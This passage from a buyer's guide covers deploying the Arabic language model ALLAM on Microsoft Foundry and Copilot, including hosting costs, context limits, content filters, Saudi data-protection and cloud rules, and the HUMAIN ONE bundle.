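Customers who bought the model from Microsoft would still carry some of the risk. For every model in the catalogue, customers are responsible for obeying the law, choosing a suitable model and adding safeguards. Each model's own licence also applies, even when Microsoft is the seller.

The categories are a rough guide. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are partner models under Anthropic's commercial terms, but Microsoft Support still helps customers who use them. HUMAIN could negotiate a similar arrangement. Before relying on a HUMAIN listing, a buyer should find out who responds to faults reported at night, whether there is an uptime commitment, and how much notice customers get before a version is retired.

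Some customers may not be able to buy a partner model. Pay-as-you-go offers are open only to billing accounts in countries the provider has chosen. Customers who bought their Azure subscription through a reseller under Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider programme can't use it to buy third-party models. The person who deploys the model also needs permission to accept Marketplace terms, which an IT department may reserve for a few administrators. These restrictions are worth checking before setting a start date for the pilot.

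### Renting machines or paying by the token

With pay-per-token deployment, Microsoft runs the model and the customer pays for input and output tokens. This suits trials and irregular traffic, because an idle month costs almost nothing. Provisioned throughput reserves capacity for a fixed charge, which suits steady, heavy use where response times must be predictable. Microsoft offers this option for models it sells itself, so ALLAM would probably qualify only if Microsoft became the seller.

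The remaining type is managed compute, where the model runs on machines or graphics processors (GPUs) reserved for the customer. The name covers two services. The older one rents virtual machines by the minute and needs a hub-based project, a type of workspace that exists only in the previous ("classic") Foundry portal. Microsoft lists these projects among the features that customers have to migrate. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) introduced the newer service in June. This service charges by the GPU-hour and chooses the hardware for the customer. It started as a preview that required registration and had no service-level agreement, and Microsoft advised against using it in production.

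Microsoft's guidance conflicts on which of these services to use for ALLAM. Microsoft listed SDAIA's model under the older service in May 2026 and under the newer one in June. But a separate June guide limits the newer service to models from the Hugging Face collection, a selection of open models that Microsoft screens and prepares. Microsoft probably carried SDAIA's entry over from the earlier list, in which case ALLaM-2-7b-instruct still needs the classic portal. The "Deployment options" filter in the catalogue should show which service applies. HUMAIN's newer 7-billion-parameter preview is on Hugging Face, but that alone doesn't put it in Microsoft's selection.

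| Deployment type | Customer pays for | Suits | Prospects for ALLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | Input and output tokens | Trials, irregular traffic | Needs a new hosted listing |
| Provisioned throughput | Reserved capacity | Steady, heavy traffic | Probably only if Microsoft sells the model |
| Older managed compute | Virtual machine time | Customers who want a fixed region and their own machine | Likely route for ALLaM-2-7b-instruct |
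| Newer managed compute | GPU-hours | Open models, without running the servers | Unclear for ALLaM-2; no private models at launch |

The newer service's prices give an idea of what hosting costs. At launch an A100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, cost $3.95 an hour and the faster H100 cost $7.91. The formula is GPUs per copy of the model, times copies, times hours, times the hourly rate. One A100 running through a 30-day month therefore costs

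$$1\times 1\times 720\times \$3.95=\$2{,}844,$$

whether employees send ten questions or a hundred thousand. A second copy, to keep the agent running if the first fails, doubles the bill. Running one copy for 11 hours on each of 22 working days would cut it to about $956. The newer service can shut an idle deployment down automatically, although the first employee of the morning may then have to wait for the model to load. Microsoft says that it charges the same for these GPUs as for equivalent ones in virtual machines, so the sum is a fair first estimate for the older service too, if the machine has only one GPU.

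Paying by the token is cheaper until traffic becomes heavy. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens for a hosted model, $2,844 would buy 1.42 billion tokens, or about 474,000 requests of 3,000 tokens each. Few first pilots come close to that volume, so a small model with free weights can easily cost more than a stronger hosted one.

A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits comfortably on one A100. ALLAM 34B would take up about 68 gigabytes. That would leave little of the card's memory for the text of users' conversations, so HUMAIN might have to compress the model or specify two GPUs.

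### Regions and fine-tuning

The deployment type also limits where the model can run. The older managed compute processes requests in the region the customer picks. The newer version launched with global processing only, and Microsoft planned to add data zones, which keep processing within a group of countries. Other deployments had zones for the United States and the European Union, and Microsoft has since added an Asia-Pacific zone for OpenAI's models. None of these is a Gulf zone. Microsoft's new Saudi region could allow processing inside the kingdom, but a customer has to confirm that it is open and offers Foundry and a suitable GPU. Whether the rules allow particular data to leave the kingdom is a separate question.

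A customer that wants ALLAM to write in its house style can consider fine-tuning, which is further training on its own examples. The utility might supply a thousand past letters with the replies its best staff wrote. This can teach a model tone, layout and recurring terms. Changing facts such as tariffs belong instead in documents that the agent looks up. Fine-tuning also doesn't enlarge the context window.

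In a Microsoft blog post, *Introducing SDAIA and Their Latest Arabic LLM on Azure AI Model Catalog*, CCrestana (2024) told developers they could fine-tune ALLaM-2-7B on Azure. But the model card has no instructions for fine-tuning, and Microsoft's current documentation limits it to certain models. A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration before including fine-tuning in a project plan.

Fine-tuning elsewhere and bringing the result to Azure may not be simple either. In its June announcement, Microsoft advertises hosting for weights that customers have trained themselves, but later in the same announcement it lists the feature on the roadmap. If HUMAIN lists a successor to ALLaM-2 next year, customers who have tuned ALLaM-2 and switch to the new model can reuse their examples, but they will have to repeat the training and the safety tests.

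### Filters in Arabic

Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's service for screening text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It can also detect attempts to override a model's instructions. The screening is on by default for pay-per-token language models, but customers using managed compute have to build it in. In that case, the application sends the user's message to the filter, passes it to ALLAM if it is acceptable, and sends ALLAM's answer through the filter before showing it to the user. Microsoft bills for these checks separately, and they add some delay.

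Microsoft's overview of the catalogue gives no detection rates for Arabic or for dialects such as Najdi and Hijazi. A filter could catch a threat in formal Arabic but miss the same threat in dialect, in Latin letters or with a deliberate misspelling. It could also block legitimate messages, such as a complaint that a power cut is "killing" someone's business or a discussion of self-harm that a hospital needs to have.

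The utility can also test the filter with the harmful and harmless requests it wrote to test ALLAM. It should send them to the filter alone and count, for each variety of Arabic, how many harmful requests pass and how many harmless ones are blocked. These filters don't check whether an answer is true or politically acceptable, so an invented tariff would pass.

### Evaluation and monitoring after launch

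Foundry can compare models side by side on a customer's own data, so it is a reasonable place to run the utility's 400 test messages. It also has the newest general models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Microsoft made generally available on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). The comparison should include the content filter, because the filter can change what employees see.

Once the agent is live, the newer managed compute records the number of requests, failed requests, response times, and tokens used. It gives response times as percentiles, which are more useful than an average. If the 50th percentile is 2 seconds and the 99th is 25, half of requests take 2 seconds or less, but one in a hundred takes 25 seconds or more.

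These figures don't measure the quality of ALLAM's Arabic, so the model could begin answering Hijazi questions in English and every technical chart would look normal. The utility could have a native speaker read 50 random conversations a week, with personal details removed, and grade them by the rules used in the original test. Employees' corrections are also a good signal, because if employees rewrite most drafts before sending them, the agent is saving little time.

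The sample script in Microsoft's *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)* includes a setting that moves a deployment to a new default version of the model when one appears. A developer who copies the script could end up using an untested version to answer customers. Leaving the setting out is safer because the developer can repeat the tests on each new version before switching to it. Microsoft applies security patches to the surrounding software with or without the setting.

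### What fits in 4,096 tokens

If the instructions take 500 of ALLaM-2-7b-instruct's 4,096 tokens and the utility allows 600 for the answer, the space left for the question and any documents is

$$4{,}096-500-600=2{,}996 \text{ tokens.}$$

The model card allows a rough measurement of how many Arabic words that is. SDAIA includes a sample request, in Arabic, for instructions on making a cup of tea, and limits the answer to 200 tokens. The printed answer contains 113 Arabic words, along with list numbers and punctuation. ALLAM therefore used at most 200/113, or about 1.8 tokens per word. At that rate the remaining space holds

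$$2{,}996\times\frac{113}{200}\approx 1{,}690 \text{ words.}$$

One recipe is a tiny sample, and its words are common. Legal terms, foreign names and account numbers usually split into more tokens. At three tokens a word, the same space would hold only about 1,000 words. The utility can get a better figure in an afternoon by running a few hundred of its own letters through ALLAM's tokeniser and dividing the number of tokens by the number of words.

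Even 1,690 words is less than six pages at 300 words a page, which is enough for a two-page complaint, the relevant page of the tariff rules and a couple of model replies. A 60-page tender has about 18,000 words and would need eleven passes, plus one to combine the results, and ALLAM could easily miss that a definition on page 4 changes a penalty on page 51. Writing up the minutes of an hour-long meeting has the same problem, because at 120 words a minute the transcript is 7,200 words.

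Chat also uses up the window, because the application normally sends the earlier conversation with each new question. If an employee's question takes 100 tokens and the answer 600, each exchange adds 700. After four exchanges, the history fills 2,800 of the 2,996 tokens, leaving almost no space for a document.

Retrieval helps with some of this. The application splits the organisation's documents into passages and gives the model only those closest to the question. At 1.8 tokens a word, a 150-word passage takes about 270 tokens, so eleven passages would fit. This works when one passage contains the answer, as with "What is the deadline for disputing a bill?", but fails when the answer depends on reading every document, as with "Which of our 200 supplier contracts have no termination clause?"

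In May 2026, other models in the catalogue accepted far more tokens than ALLaM-2. Cohere's Command R+, which supports Arabic, accepted 131,072, or 32 times as many, and several Claude models accepted a million.

### Connecting ALLAM to a Copilot agent

An agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot can run on Copilot's own model or on one the customer supplies. Microsoft calls the first kind a declarative agent. The customer writes instructions, selects sources such as a folder of policies, and adds tools, while Copilot's model does the reasoning and writing. In a declarative agent, ALLAM can be used only as a tool. For example, the agent might send ALLAM a paragraph to put into better Arabic, but Copilot's model could then reword the result.

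A custom engine agent has its own model and its own logic, and Copilot is the window through which employees use it. This is the closest match to what HUMAIN described in August. For the utility, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developers deploy ALLAM in Foundry and check that it answers in the playground, a test page in the portal.
2. An administrator connects the deployment to Foundry Agent Service, the part of Foundry that runs agents. When the newer managed compute launched, this took an "Add to agent" button or a gateway, a piece of software that passes requests between the two. A model on the older service would probably need the gateway, which Microsoft (2025) introduced late in 2025 for customers' own models.
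3. The developers write the agent's instructions, connect its documents and tools, and add the content filter.
4. They publish the agent to Copilot and Teams. Microsoft (2026) made this step generally available on 10 June, and an agent no longer has to be rebuilt for each program.

The second step is the most likely to cause trouble. Agent Service expects a model to accept requests in the chat format that OpenAI's models use, but the sample requests on ALLaM-2's model card have a different structure, so the developers may need a small program to translate between them.

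The model must also be able to call tools, meaning it can reply with a structured request, such as "look up invoice 4471", that the software can carry out. Microsoft's partner list marks this ability for many models, and several well-known ones lack it. SDAIA's model card doesn't mention it. Without it, ALLAM could answer from text the application provides but could not start a search of the billing system itself.

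Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, offers a more limited connection. The builder can choose a model deployed in Foundry for an individual prompt within an agent. The utility could use ALLAM only to draft the Arabic letter, and keep the standard model selected in Copilot Studio for the rest, including handling the conversation and finding the account. Here too, the developers should first confirm that the connection accepts ALLAM's request format.

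ALLaM-2 is probably best used only for the final writing step, whether in Copilot Studio or in a custom engine agent. A general model with a long context window reads the file, calls the tools and writes a brief of a few hundred words, and ALLaM-2 turns the brief into a letter. The utility would have to pay for two models and wait for both. ALLaM-7B also has a weak record at following instructions, so it might leave out a date or an amount that was in the brief. The arrangement would be justified only if the letter were clearly better than what the general model could write in Arabic itself.

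None of these routes changes the model behind Copilot, so an employee has to open the utility's ALLAM agent to use ALLAM. In its August release, HUMAIN promised only such agents and did not say which route they would use.

### Common failures and their symptoms

Most setup problems produce a visible error. The table lists faults from Microsoft's troubleshooting guides and others that follow from the limits described above.

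| What the user or developer notices | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the model opens the classic portal | The model needs a hub-based project | Create one there |
| "Offer not available in your country/region" | The provider doesn't sell to that billing country | Ask the provider about its plans |
| Azure refuses a purchase on a reseller's subscription | Such subscriptions can't buy partner models | Use a subscription bought directly |
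| "Quota exceeded" | No allowance for that GPU; on the newer service, virtual machine quota doesn't count | Request managed compute quota |
| "Insufficient capacity" | The region has no free GPUs of that type | Try another GPU type or region |
| Status still "Creating" after 20 minutes | A large model or a regional fault | Read the status message; after 30 minutes with no message, delete and retry |
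| Error 404 on a chat request | Wrong deployment name, unfinished deployment, or a model without a chat interface | Check them in that order |
| An answer stops in mid-sentence | The limit on output tokens is too low | Raise it and shorten the input |
| The agent stops working until the next billing period | The subscription has reached its spending limit | Set earlier cost alerts |

In SDAIA's own model card, the English version of a tea recipe cuts off at "use an electric kettle to" because the sample request allowed only 200 tokens. When a subscription reaches its spending limit, Microsoft disables the whole subscription, including anything else the customer runs there.

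Failures that produce no error message are harder to catch. When a request is too long for the context window, some applications return an error, but others drop the oldest text without warning. If that text includes the instruction never to promise refunds, the agent may start promising them in long conversations while still following the instruction in short ones. Tests should therefore include some conversations of ten or more exchanges. A missing content filter is also easy to miss, because the agent still answers ordinary questions normally. The simplest check is to test the agent after every change with a message that the filter should block.

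An agent can also answer in good Arabic without using ALLAM if someone left the standard model selected or the ALLAM step never ran. Employees probably wouldn't notice, so the utility could judge ALLAM by another model's answers. To check, a developer can send one question through Copilot and watch the request count on the ALLAM deployment. If the count doesn't rise, another model wrote the answer.

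## Deciding where data may be stored and processed

In early December 2026, a Saudi organisation could not count on keeping an ALLAM agent and Copilot entirely inside the kingdom. Microsoft had promised to open its Saudi cloud region in November but still listed it as "coming soon" late that month, and it had not announced a date for processing Copilot prompts there. Many private companies can lawfully start anyway, because Saudi law allows them to send personal data abroad under certain conditions, but government bodies have much less freedom to do so.

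Buyers do best to classify the data first, then find the rules for that class, and then check where each component stores and processes the data. A supplier's claim that a product is "sovereign" is a poor starting point, because suppliers use the word for several things.

### What "sovereign" can mean

If a ministry keeps its files on a cloud server in Riyadh, its AI agent may still send passages from them to a model in Dubai. An engineer in a third country may log in to repair a fault and see some of the text. A US court may order the company that runs the server to hand over the files.

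Where data is stored, where the model runs, who operates the system and which country's courts can compel access are separate questions. A promise of data residency usually covers only the first. A buyer should ask for written answers to all four, since a supplier can truthfully call a product sovereign based on its answer to just one.

### Classifying the data

Saudi public bodies classify data under a policy from the National Data Management Office, which is part of SDAIA. The policy has four levels, based on the harm that disclosure would cause.

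| Level | Harm from disclosure | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Exceptionally grave, for instance to national security | Defence plans |
| Secret | Serious | Weak points in a power grid |
| Restricted | Limited | Internal correspondence, most staff files |
| Public | None | Published tariffs |

The examples are illustrative, because each body classifies its own data. A search index of thousands of restricted maintenance reports might reveal the weak points of a whole grid, so the collection may need a higher classification than any single report. An agent can increase this risk by answering questions that draw on all the reports at once.

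A private company has to use these levels when it handles government data under a contract, but not for its own records. It also has to separate out personal data and identify which of it is sensitive, including data on health, religion, biometrics and criminal records. Salaries are personal data but are not on the law's sensitive list.

### When personal data may leave the kingdom

The Personal Data Protection Law dates from 2021 and became fully enforceable in September 2024. It covers processing inside Saudi Arabia and foreign companies that process the data of people living there. SDAIA, which enforces the law, also started ALLAM, one of the products that customers will be assessing under its rules.

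The original text of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law came close to banning transfers abroad. The government relaxed it in 2023, before it took effect, so guides written earlier can be badly misleading. Under the amended Article 29, an organisation may transfer personal data abroad only for a permitted purpose, such as carrying out an agreement with the person concerned. The transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, the destination must protect personal data adequately, and the organisation may send only the minimum it needs.

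If SDAIA has not recognised the destination as adequate, a separate transfer regulation, amended in 2024, allows other ways to transfer the data. The most practical one for a Copilot customer is probably SDAIA's standard contractual clauses, a fixed set of data protection terms that both parties sign. The customer must also assess the risks of the transfer. The same requirement applies to continuous or large-scale transfers of sensitive data, which an HR agent could easily produce.

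Article 29 covers both transferring data outside the kingdom and disclosing it to a party there. It may therefore apply when a support engineer in another country reads a Saudi employee's record, even if the file never leaves Riyadh. The employer remains responsible when it hires Microsoft or HUMAIN to process data. The maximum fine is 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), which a court can double for repeat violations.

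### Rules for clouds and regulated sectors

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud providers under the Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations, which replaced an earlier framework in 2023. Providers register in classes A to D, with the higher classes for more sensitive data. Earlier versions of the framework barred customers from moving the most sensitive government content abroad, even temporarily (in a cache, for example), unless another law expressly allowed it. A government buyer should assume that its data must stay with a suitably registered provider in Saudi Arabia until CST or its own lawyers confirm otherwise.

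The National Cybersecurity Authority's separate cloud controls cover storage, processing, disaster recovery, monitoring and support. Banks must also follow the Saudi Central Bank's cybersecurity framework. The central bank prefers cloud services located in Saudi Arabia, and banks need its explicit approval to use services abroad.

Google's Dammam region has a class C registration and an assessment under the cybersecurity authority's controls, according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a survey of Saudi cloud regions by the software developer آيفينيكس. Microsoft's announcements of its region don't mention a class. Government buyers should ask for the certificate and check that it covers the service they want. Saudi regulators have revised most of these rules since 2020, so compliance teams should work from the current Arabic texts on the regulators' websites.

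### Microsoft's Saudi region

In February, Microsoft (2026) said that customers could use the new region, Saudi Arabia East, from the fourth quarter. At the end of August, Microsoft (2026) narrowed this to November. On 28 November, آيفينيكس found the region still marked "coming soon" on Microsoft's public list. This doesn't prove a delay, because Microsoft often updates such pages on the day a region opens. But a moderator on Microsoft's forum had described the fourth quarter as a target, not a confirmed date, and a project plan should also treat it as a target.

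The region is in Dammam and has three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others can continue. The list shows no paired region, the second site that Azure uses for some automatic backups. A customer that wants a copy of its data in another city may therefore have to send it abroad or use another supplier. Oracle promotes its regions in Jeddah and Riyadh for this purpose.

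Microsoft has not yet confirmed that ALLAM, or any other model in the Foundry catalogue, will run in Dammam. It has not published a list of services for the region's opening, and in its August announcement it promised only "supported" services and "eligible" workloads.

Even after the region opens, a project created in Dammam could store its files there but send every prompt to a model elsewhere, because some Foundry deployments process requests globally. Developers could easily miss this, so they need to check the region of both the project and the model deployment.

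Until then, the nearest Azure regions are in Dubai and Doha, both on Microsoft's *Azure regions list*. They would give Saudi users fast responses, but they count as foreign under Saudi law. According to Middle East AI News, Google and Oracle already have regions in the kingdom, and AWS plans to open one in December. A customer could run the downloadable 7-billion-parameter ALLAM on one of those clouds, but any connection to Copilot would still send data to Microsoft's systems.

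### Where Copilot processes a prompt

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a letter, Microsoft stores the question and the answer, including references to the documents used. The model also has to process the question and the letter somewhere to write the summary. Microsoft makes separate commitments about where it stores data and where it processes it, and it has made neither commitment for Saudi Arabia.

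Microsoft's standard contract terms on where Copilot data is stored cover customers who signed up in certain countries. In June 2026, these included the United Arab Emirates and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia. Customers elsewhere can buy Advanced Data Residency, an add-on that keeps stored data in their country, but only where Microsoft offers local storage for Microsoft 365. A Microsoft overview from March 2025 listed Saudi Arabia among the places where the company planned to offer local storage. The add-on requires a subscription for every user in the organisation, including those without Copilot, and an administrator has to opt in before Microsoft moves existing data.

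Microsoft announced in November 2025 that by the end of 2026 it would let customers in 15 countries choose to have their Copilot prompts processed domestically. The list includes the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. The commitment applies only "under normal operations", so prompts could still be processed abroad during a failure, and it covers only models hosted on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models.

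That second limit matters more now that Copilot customers can choose among models. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that Microsoft would bring Anthropic's Claude inside its European data boundary only in November 2026. So two employees in the same office can send prompts to different places by picking different models. An organisation with strict location rules should have an administrator turn off the models that don't meet them.

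### What Abu Dhabi has that Riyadh lacks

Abu Dhabi's government announced in July 2026 that it had extended Copilot to tens of thousands of civil servants. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, every licence came with Advanced Data Residency, "ensuring that all AI processing takes place within UAE borders". Microsoft's terms describe that add-on as a commitment about stored data, so the add-on alone wouldn't ensure that processing stays in the UAE.

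Abu Dhabi probably also uses the separate option for in-country processing. Zawya reported that Microsoft planned to offer it to "qualified" Emirati organisations in early 2026, from data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. If Abu Dhabi does use it, the claim is probably right for ordinary Copilot use with OpenAI's models. "All" may still be an overstatement, because the service has an exception for abnormal operations and the announcement doesn't specify which models civil servants may use.

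| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Azure region | Open in Dubai | "Coming soon" on 28 November 2026 |
| Copilot storage in standard terms | Yes | Not in June 2026 |
| Copilot processing in the country | Planned for 2026; Abu Dhabi says it has it | Not among the 15 countries |

Abu Dhabi is a good precedent for what a Saudi ministry could demand from Microsoft, but it doesn't show that the ministry can buy the same thing today. Opening the Dammam region won't automatically make it available, because the Azure region and the Copilot commitments are separate products that Microsoft has to add individually.

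### Models on the customer's own hardware

In October 2026 Microsoft reorganised its sovereign cloud products into three groups: extra controls in its public cloud, private clouds that customers run themselves, and clouds run by partners. Financial Express' *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud, AI capabilities* reports that Microsoft will roll out the new features across regions over time.

In the public cloud, the most useful feature for a Saudi customer may be external key management. The customer keeps the root encryption key on its own hardware or with a third party it trusts, and can cut off access to stored data by withholding the key. The feature is generally available, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026). But a language model can't work on ordinary encrypted text, so the system has to decrypt a prompt before ALLAM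 can process it. External key management therefore protects stored data far better than live conversations.

Another new feature, Data Guardian, lets an EU partner oversee Microsoft engineers when they access customers' systems remotely (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). It covers only systems in the European Union and its free-trade neighbours. Saudi customers could ask for a Saudi equivalent. For now they can use Customer Lockbox, an older Microsoft control that lets them approve an engineer's access in certain support cases.

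Organisations that can't use a public cloud can consider Foundry Local. It runs models on Azure Local, Microsoft's cloud software for machines in the customer's own building, and can work with no internet connection. Microsoft made it generally available on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). That release included search over the organisation's own documents, but the safety filters and the service for building agents were still in preview. A ministry could therefore put a document search tool into production sooner than a full agent.

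Customers can choose models from a catalogue or bring their own "supported" ones, according to Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention ALLAM. Customers could use the small, downloadable ALLAM if it proved compatible, which a technical trial could establish. They would need HUMAIN's agreement to use ALLAM 34B.

A customer who takes this route controls where the model runs and who operates it, but has to pay for hardware and do without Copilot, and so loses half of what the bundle is meant to offer. Zawya's *Microsoft advances sovereign private cloud with secure AI and fully disconnected capabilities* reported in February that the disconnected version of Microsoft's office software consists of Exchange Server, SharePoint Server and Skype for Business Server.

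A partner cloud could be a compromise. One example is France's Bleu, which is run independently but built on Microsoft's technology. PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität* reports that Microsoft also plans to let local operators serve several customers from one Azure Local installation. HUMAIN already builds data centres and would be an obvious candidate for local operator in Saudi Arabia, but neither company has announced such a plan.

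### Whose courts can compel access

The US CLOUD Act grew out of a case against Microsoft. In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under US jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored, so moving the bundle from Dubai to Dammam would not change this obligation.

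Under the act, US prosecutors generally still need a judge's warrant to get the contents of messages and files stored in Azure. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's procedure for this covers only countries that have a data agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Saudi Arabia is not known to have one. Microsoft could still argue under general legal principles that an order conflicts with Saudi law, but the outcome would be less certain. Orders for foreign intelligence come under separate US laws.

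Microsoft says it tries to redirect agencies to the customer, tells the customer about an order unless the law forbids it, and challenges requests for business and public-sector data wherever it has a lawful basis. These commitments are useful, but they can't override a valid order. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that such a transfer had never happened.

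HUMAIN's August releases don't address such orders. The company seems to be addressing sovereignty through separate products, including the Saudi stack it planned for December and its collaboration with Mistral. These might reduce exposure to US courts, but HUMAIN also hopes to list its shares in New York, which would strengthen a US court's claim to jurisdiction over the company.

If Azure hosts the bundle in Dammam, HUMAIN could fairly say that the stored data are resident in Saudi Arabia, but not that only Saudi courts can order access to them. Whether this matters depends on the data. A US prosecutor would have little interest in a retailer's leave policies, but might be very interested in a state company's files on sanctioned trading partners.

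### Objections to hosting data in Saudi Arabia

For some people, Saudi authorities pose the greater danger. In May 2023 Human Rights Watch called on Microsoft to suspend its plan for a Saudi data centre until the company could show how it would reduce the risk of serious abuses. The group's concerns included the kingdom's record of surveillance and of imprisoning critics, and exceptions in the data protection law that let public bodies obtain personal data on broad grounds such as security. In 2021 Access Now and dozens of other groups and individuals had raised similar objections to Google's planned Saudi region, which Google opened in 2023.

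The groups could cite the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a US jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he passed on information about users. Prosecutors accused another employee, who had left for Saudi Arabia by then, of looking up thousands of accounts for Saudi officials. Both had worked in the United States, so keeping data out of Saudi Arabia wouldn't have prevented this. But hosting data in Saudi Arabia adds staff and equipment there, as well as a company that Saudi courts can fine or close.

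Microsoft's published policies answer part of the objection. The company says it weighs human rights risks when it operates data centres in difficult countries. It has also signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, whose signatories want governments to approach customers first and want customers to be told about requests. These principles protect employers better than employees. If the customer is a Saudi ministry, approaching it first does not protect the civil servant whose messages the authorities want. Outsiders also can't test Microsoft's conduct in a region that hasn't opened yet.

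The concern also applies outside the kingdom because HUMAIN wants to sell the bundle across the Middle East and Africa. A Kenyan newspaper or an Egyptian charity isn't legally required to keep data in Saudi Arabia and could have good reasons not to. Their contracts should specify a region outside the kingdom and limit access by HUMAIN's staff.

### Tracing an Arabic HR agent

The Saudi utility from the earlier examples now wants an HR agent. An employee opens it in Teams and asks in Arabic, "How much sick leave do I have left after my operation?" The question contains health data, so the stricter rules for sensitive data apply. The utility must first find out whether it counts as a public body. If it does, the question also needs a government classification, probably restricted.

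The next task is to list every component that handles the question or the records behind it.

| Component | What it may hold | What to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and Copilot | The question, the answer and their history | Where Microsoft stores them, and where any Copilot model reads them |
| Agent software in Foundry | The employee's identity and the conversation | Region of the project and its storage |
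| Search index | HR policies, perhaps staff files | Region, and whether staff files need to be there |
| HR database | Leave, pay and medical certificates | Which fields the agent can read |
| ALLAM | Whatever text the agent sends | Region of the machine |
| Content filter | The question and ALLAM's answer | Its own region, which may differ from ALLAM's |
| Logs and test samples | Copies of real conversations | Location, readers and deletion date |
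| HUMAIN ONE, if included | Data from any connected application | Azure region, HUMAIN's access and subcontractors |

Suppose the HR database is in Riyadh and the utility rents a machine for ALLAM in Dubai. When the agent looks up the balance and sends ALLAM the employee's name, the medical certificate and the leave rules, health data leave the kingdom, although the database hasn't moved. If the conversation log is in Europe, a copy goes there too.

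The utility can remove most of this. The HR system can calculate the balance itself, and the agent can send ALLAM only "12 days remain" and the relevant rule. ALLAM can write a polite sentence in Arabic without a name or a diagnosis, and the agent can then insert the name in Riyadh.

The employee's original question is harder to deal with, because it passes through Teams before the agent can remove anything. Moving ALLAM to a server in Riyadh wouldn't change that. The utility could replace free text with a menu ("Check my sick leave") so that employees have no reason to mention surgery. Or it could handle sensitive HR questions on an internal website that runs outside Microsoft's cloud, and keep the Copilot agent for general policy questions.

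If the utility is a private company, it could probably launch the reduced version from Dubai once it has signed the standard clauses and completed the risk assessment. If it is a public body, it should wait for written confirmation that its class of data may use each service in the table, or run the agent on its own hardware. In both cases, an engineer should send a question from a made-up employee through the finished system and check every log and backup for copies, because diagrams tend to leave out debugging logs turned on during the pilot.

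## Working out whether the HUMAIN ONE and Copilot bundle pays

As of early December 2026, HUMAIN and Microsoft do not appear to have published a price for the bundle, so a buyer can calculate the cost of Microsoft's half only. At list price, Copilot pays for itself if it gives an employee who costs $25 an hour a little over an hour more for useful work each month. The best evidence suggests that it can save that much time in offices where people spend much of the day on email. HUMAIN ONE has no comparable evidence, and several of its functions duplicate Copilot's. Buyers should price and test the two products separately, even if the companies sell them together.

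### From a request to an action

Suppose an employee of the Saudi utility opens HUMAIN ONE and types in Arabic, "I'd like to take next week off." HUMAIN's descriptions suggest roughly these steps:

1. A language model works out what the employee wants and whether any detail is missing.
2. An orchestration engine, the software that shares work out among agents, picks the agent for the job. Here it is the Leave Manager.
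3. The agent connects to the HR system, which can be the utility's existing one or HUMAIN's own, and looks up the leave balance and the policy.
4. The agent submits the request, obtains approval and records the leave.

The approval is the vaguest part. In its launch announcement, HUMAIN (2025) wrote that the Leave Manager "automates" requests and approvals, which could mean that it reminds a manager to decide or that it decides by itself. The difference is minor for a week's leave but serious for a payment to a supplier. A buyer should ask for a list of the actions each agent can complete without a person, and for the ability to remove actions from it.

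HUMAIN first planned HUMAIN ONE under the name HUMAIN OS. In May 2025 it was aiming for an August launch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN developing game-changing AI OS platform*. It launched the product on 28 October 2025 at an investment conference in Riyadh, with agents for leave, travel expenses, payroll, recruitment and employees' questions. Another agent drafts non-disclosure agreements and gets them signed with government-certified digital signatures. ALLAM was the main language model, and all the models ran in Dammam on hardware from Groq, a US chip company.

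At that launch, HUMAIN described its HR system as already live. Ten months later, it listed HR among the "further plans" for the Microsoft bundle. HUMAIN may need to rebuild the HR agents for Azure, or it may want to start the bundle with more general features. A buyer who wants the bundle mainly for HR should see those agents running on Azure before signing.

In May 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced a version of HUMAIN ONE that runs on AWS instead of Microsoft's cloud, to be sold worldwide through Amazon's online marketplace. It includes HUMAIN Guardian, which checks the quality of agents' work, and HUMAIN Eye, which looks for security problems. A quote for the AWS version would help buyers estimate how much of the bundle's price is for HUMAIN ONE.

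The best-documented user is HUMAIN itself. Its employees access more than 150 agents through HUMAIN ONE, for work from payroll to project management, according to AI Magazine's *HUMAIN's Bold Leap into Agentic AI* (2026). But HUMAIN is a new company that could design its processes around agents, which would be harder for a utility with a 15-year-old billing system. HUMAIN's first US customer, Turing, is also helping to build HUMAIN ONE's marketplace for agents, so its purchase is weak evidence of outside demand.

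The marketplace would let companies install agents made by HUMAIN or other developers. Arab News' *Dawn of a new AI economy with enterprise agent marketplace* reported that every agent would first have to pass accuracy and security tests, and that HUMAIN had set no launch date. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, may supply some of the agents, but it and HUMAIN have only agreed to explore agents for tax and zakat (the Islamic levy that Saudi companies pay), internal audit and checks on customers' identities. These agents shouldn't count towards the value of a contract signed now.

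### How Microsoft's IQ gives agents context

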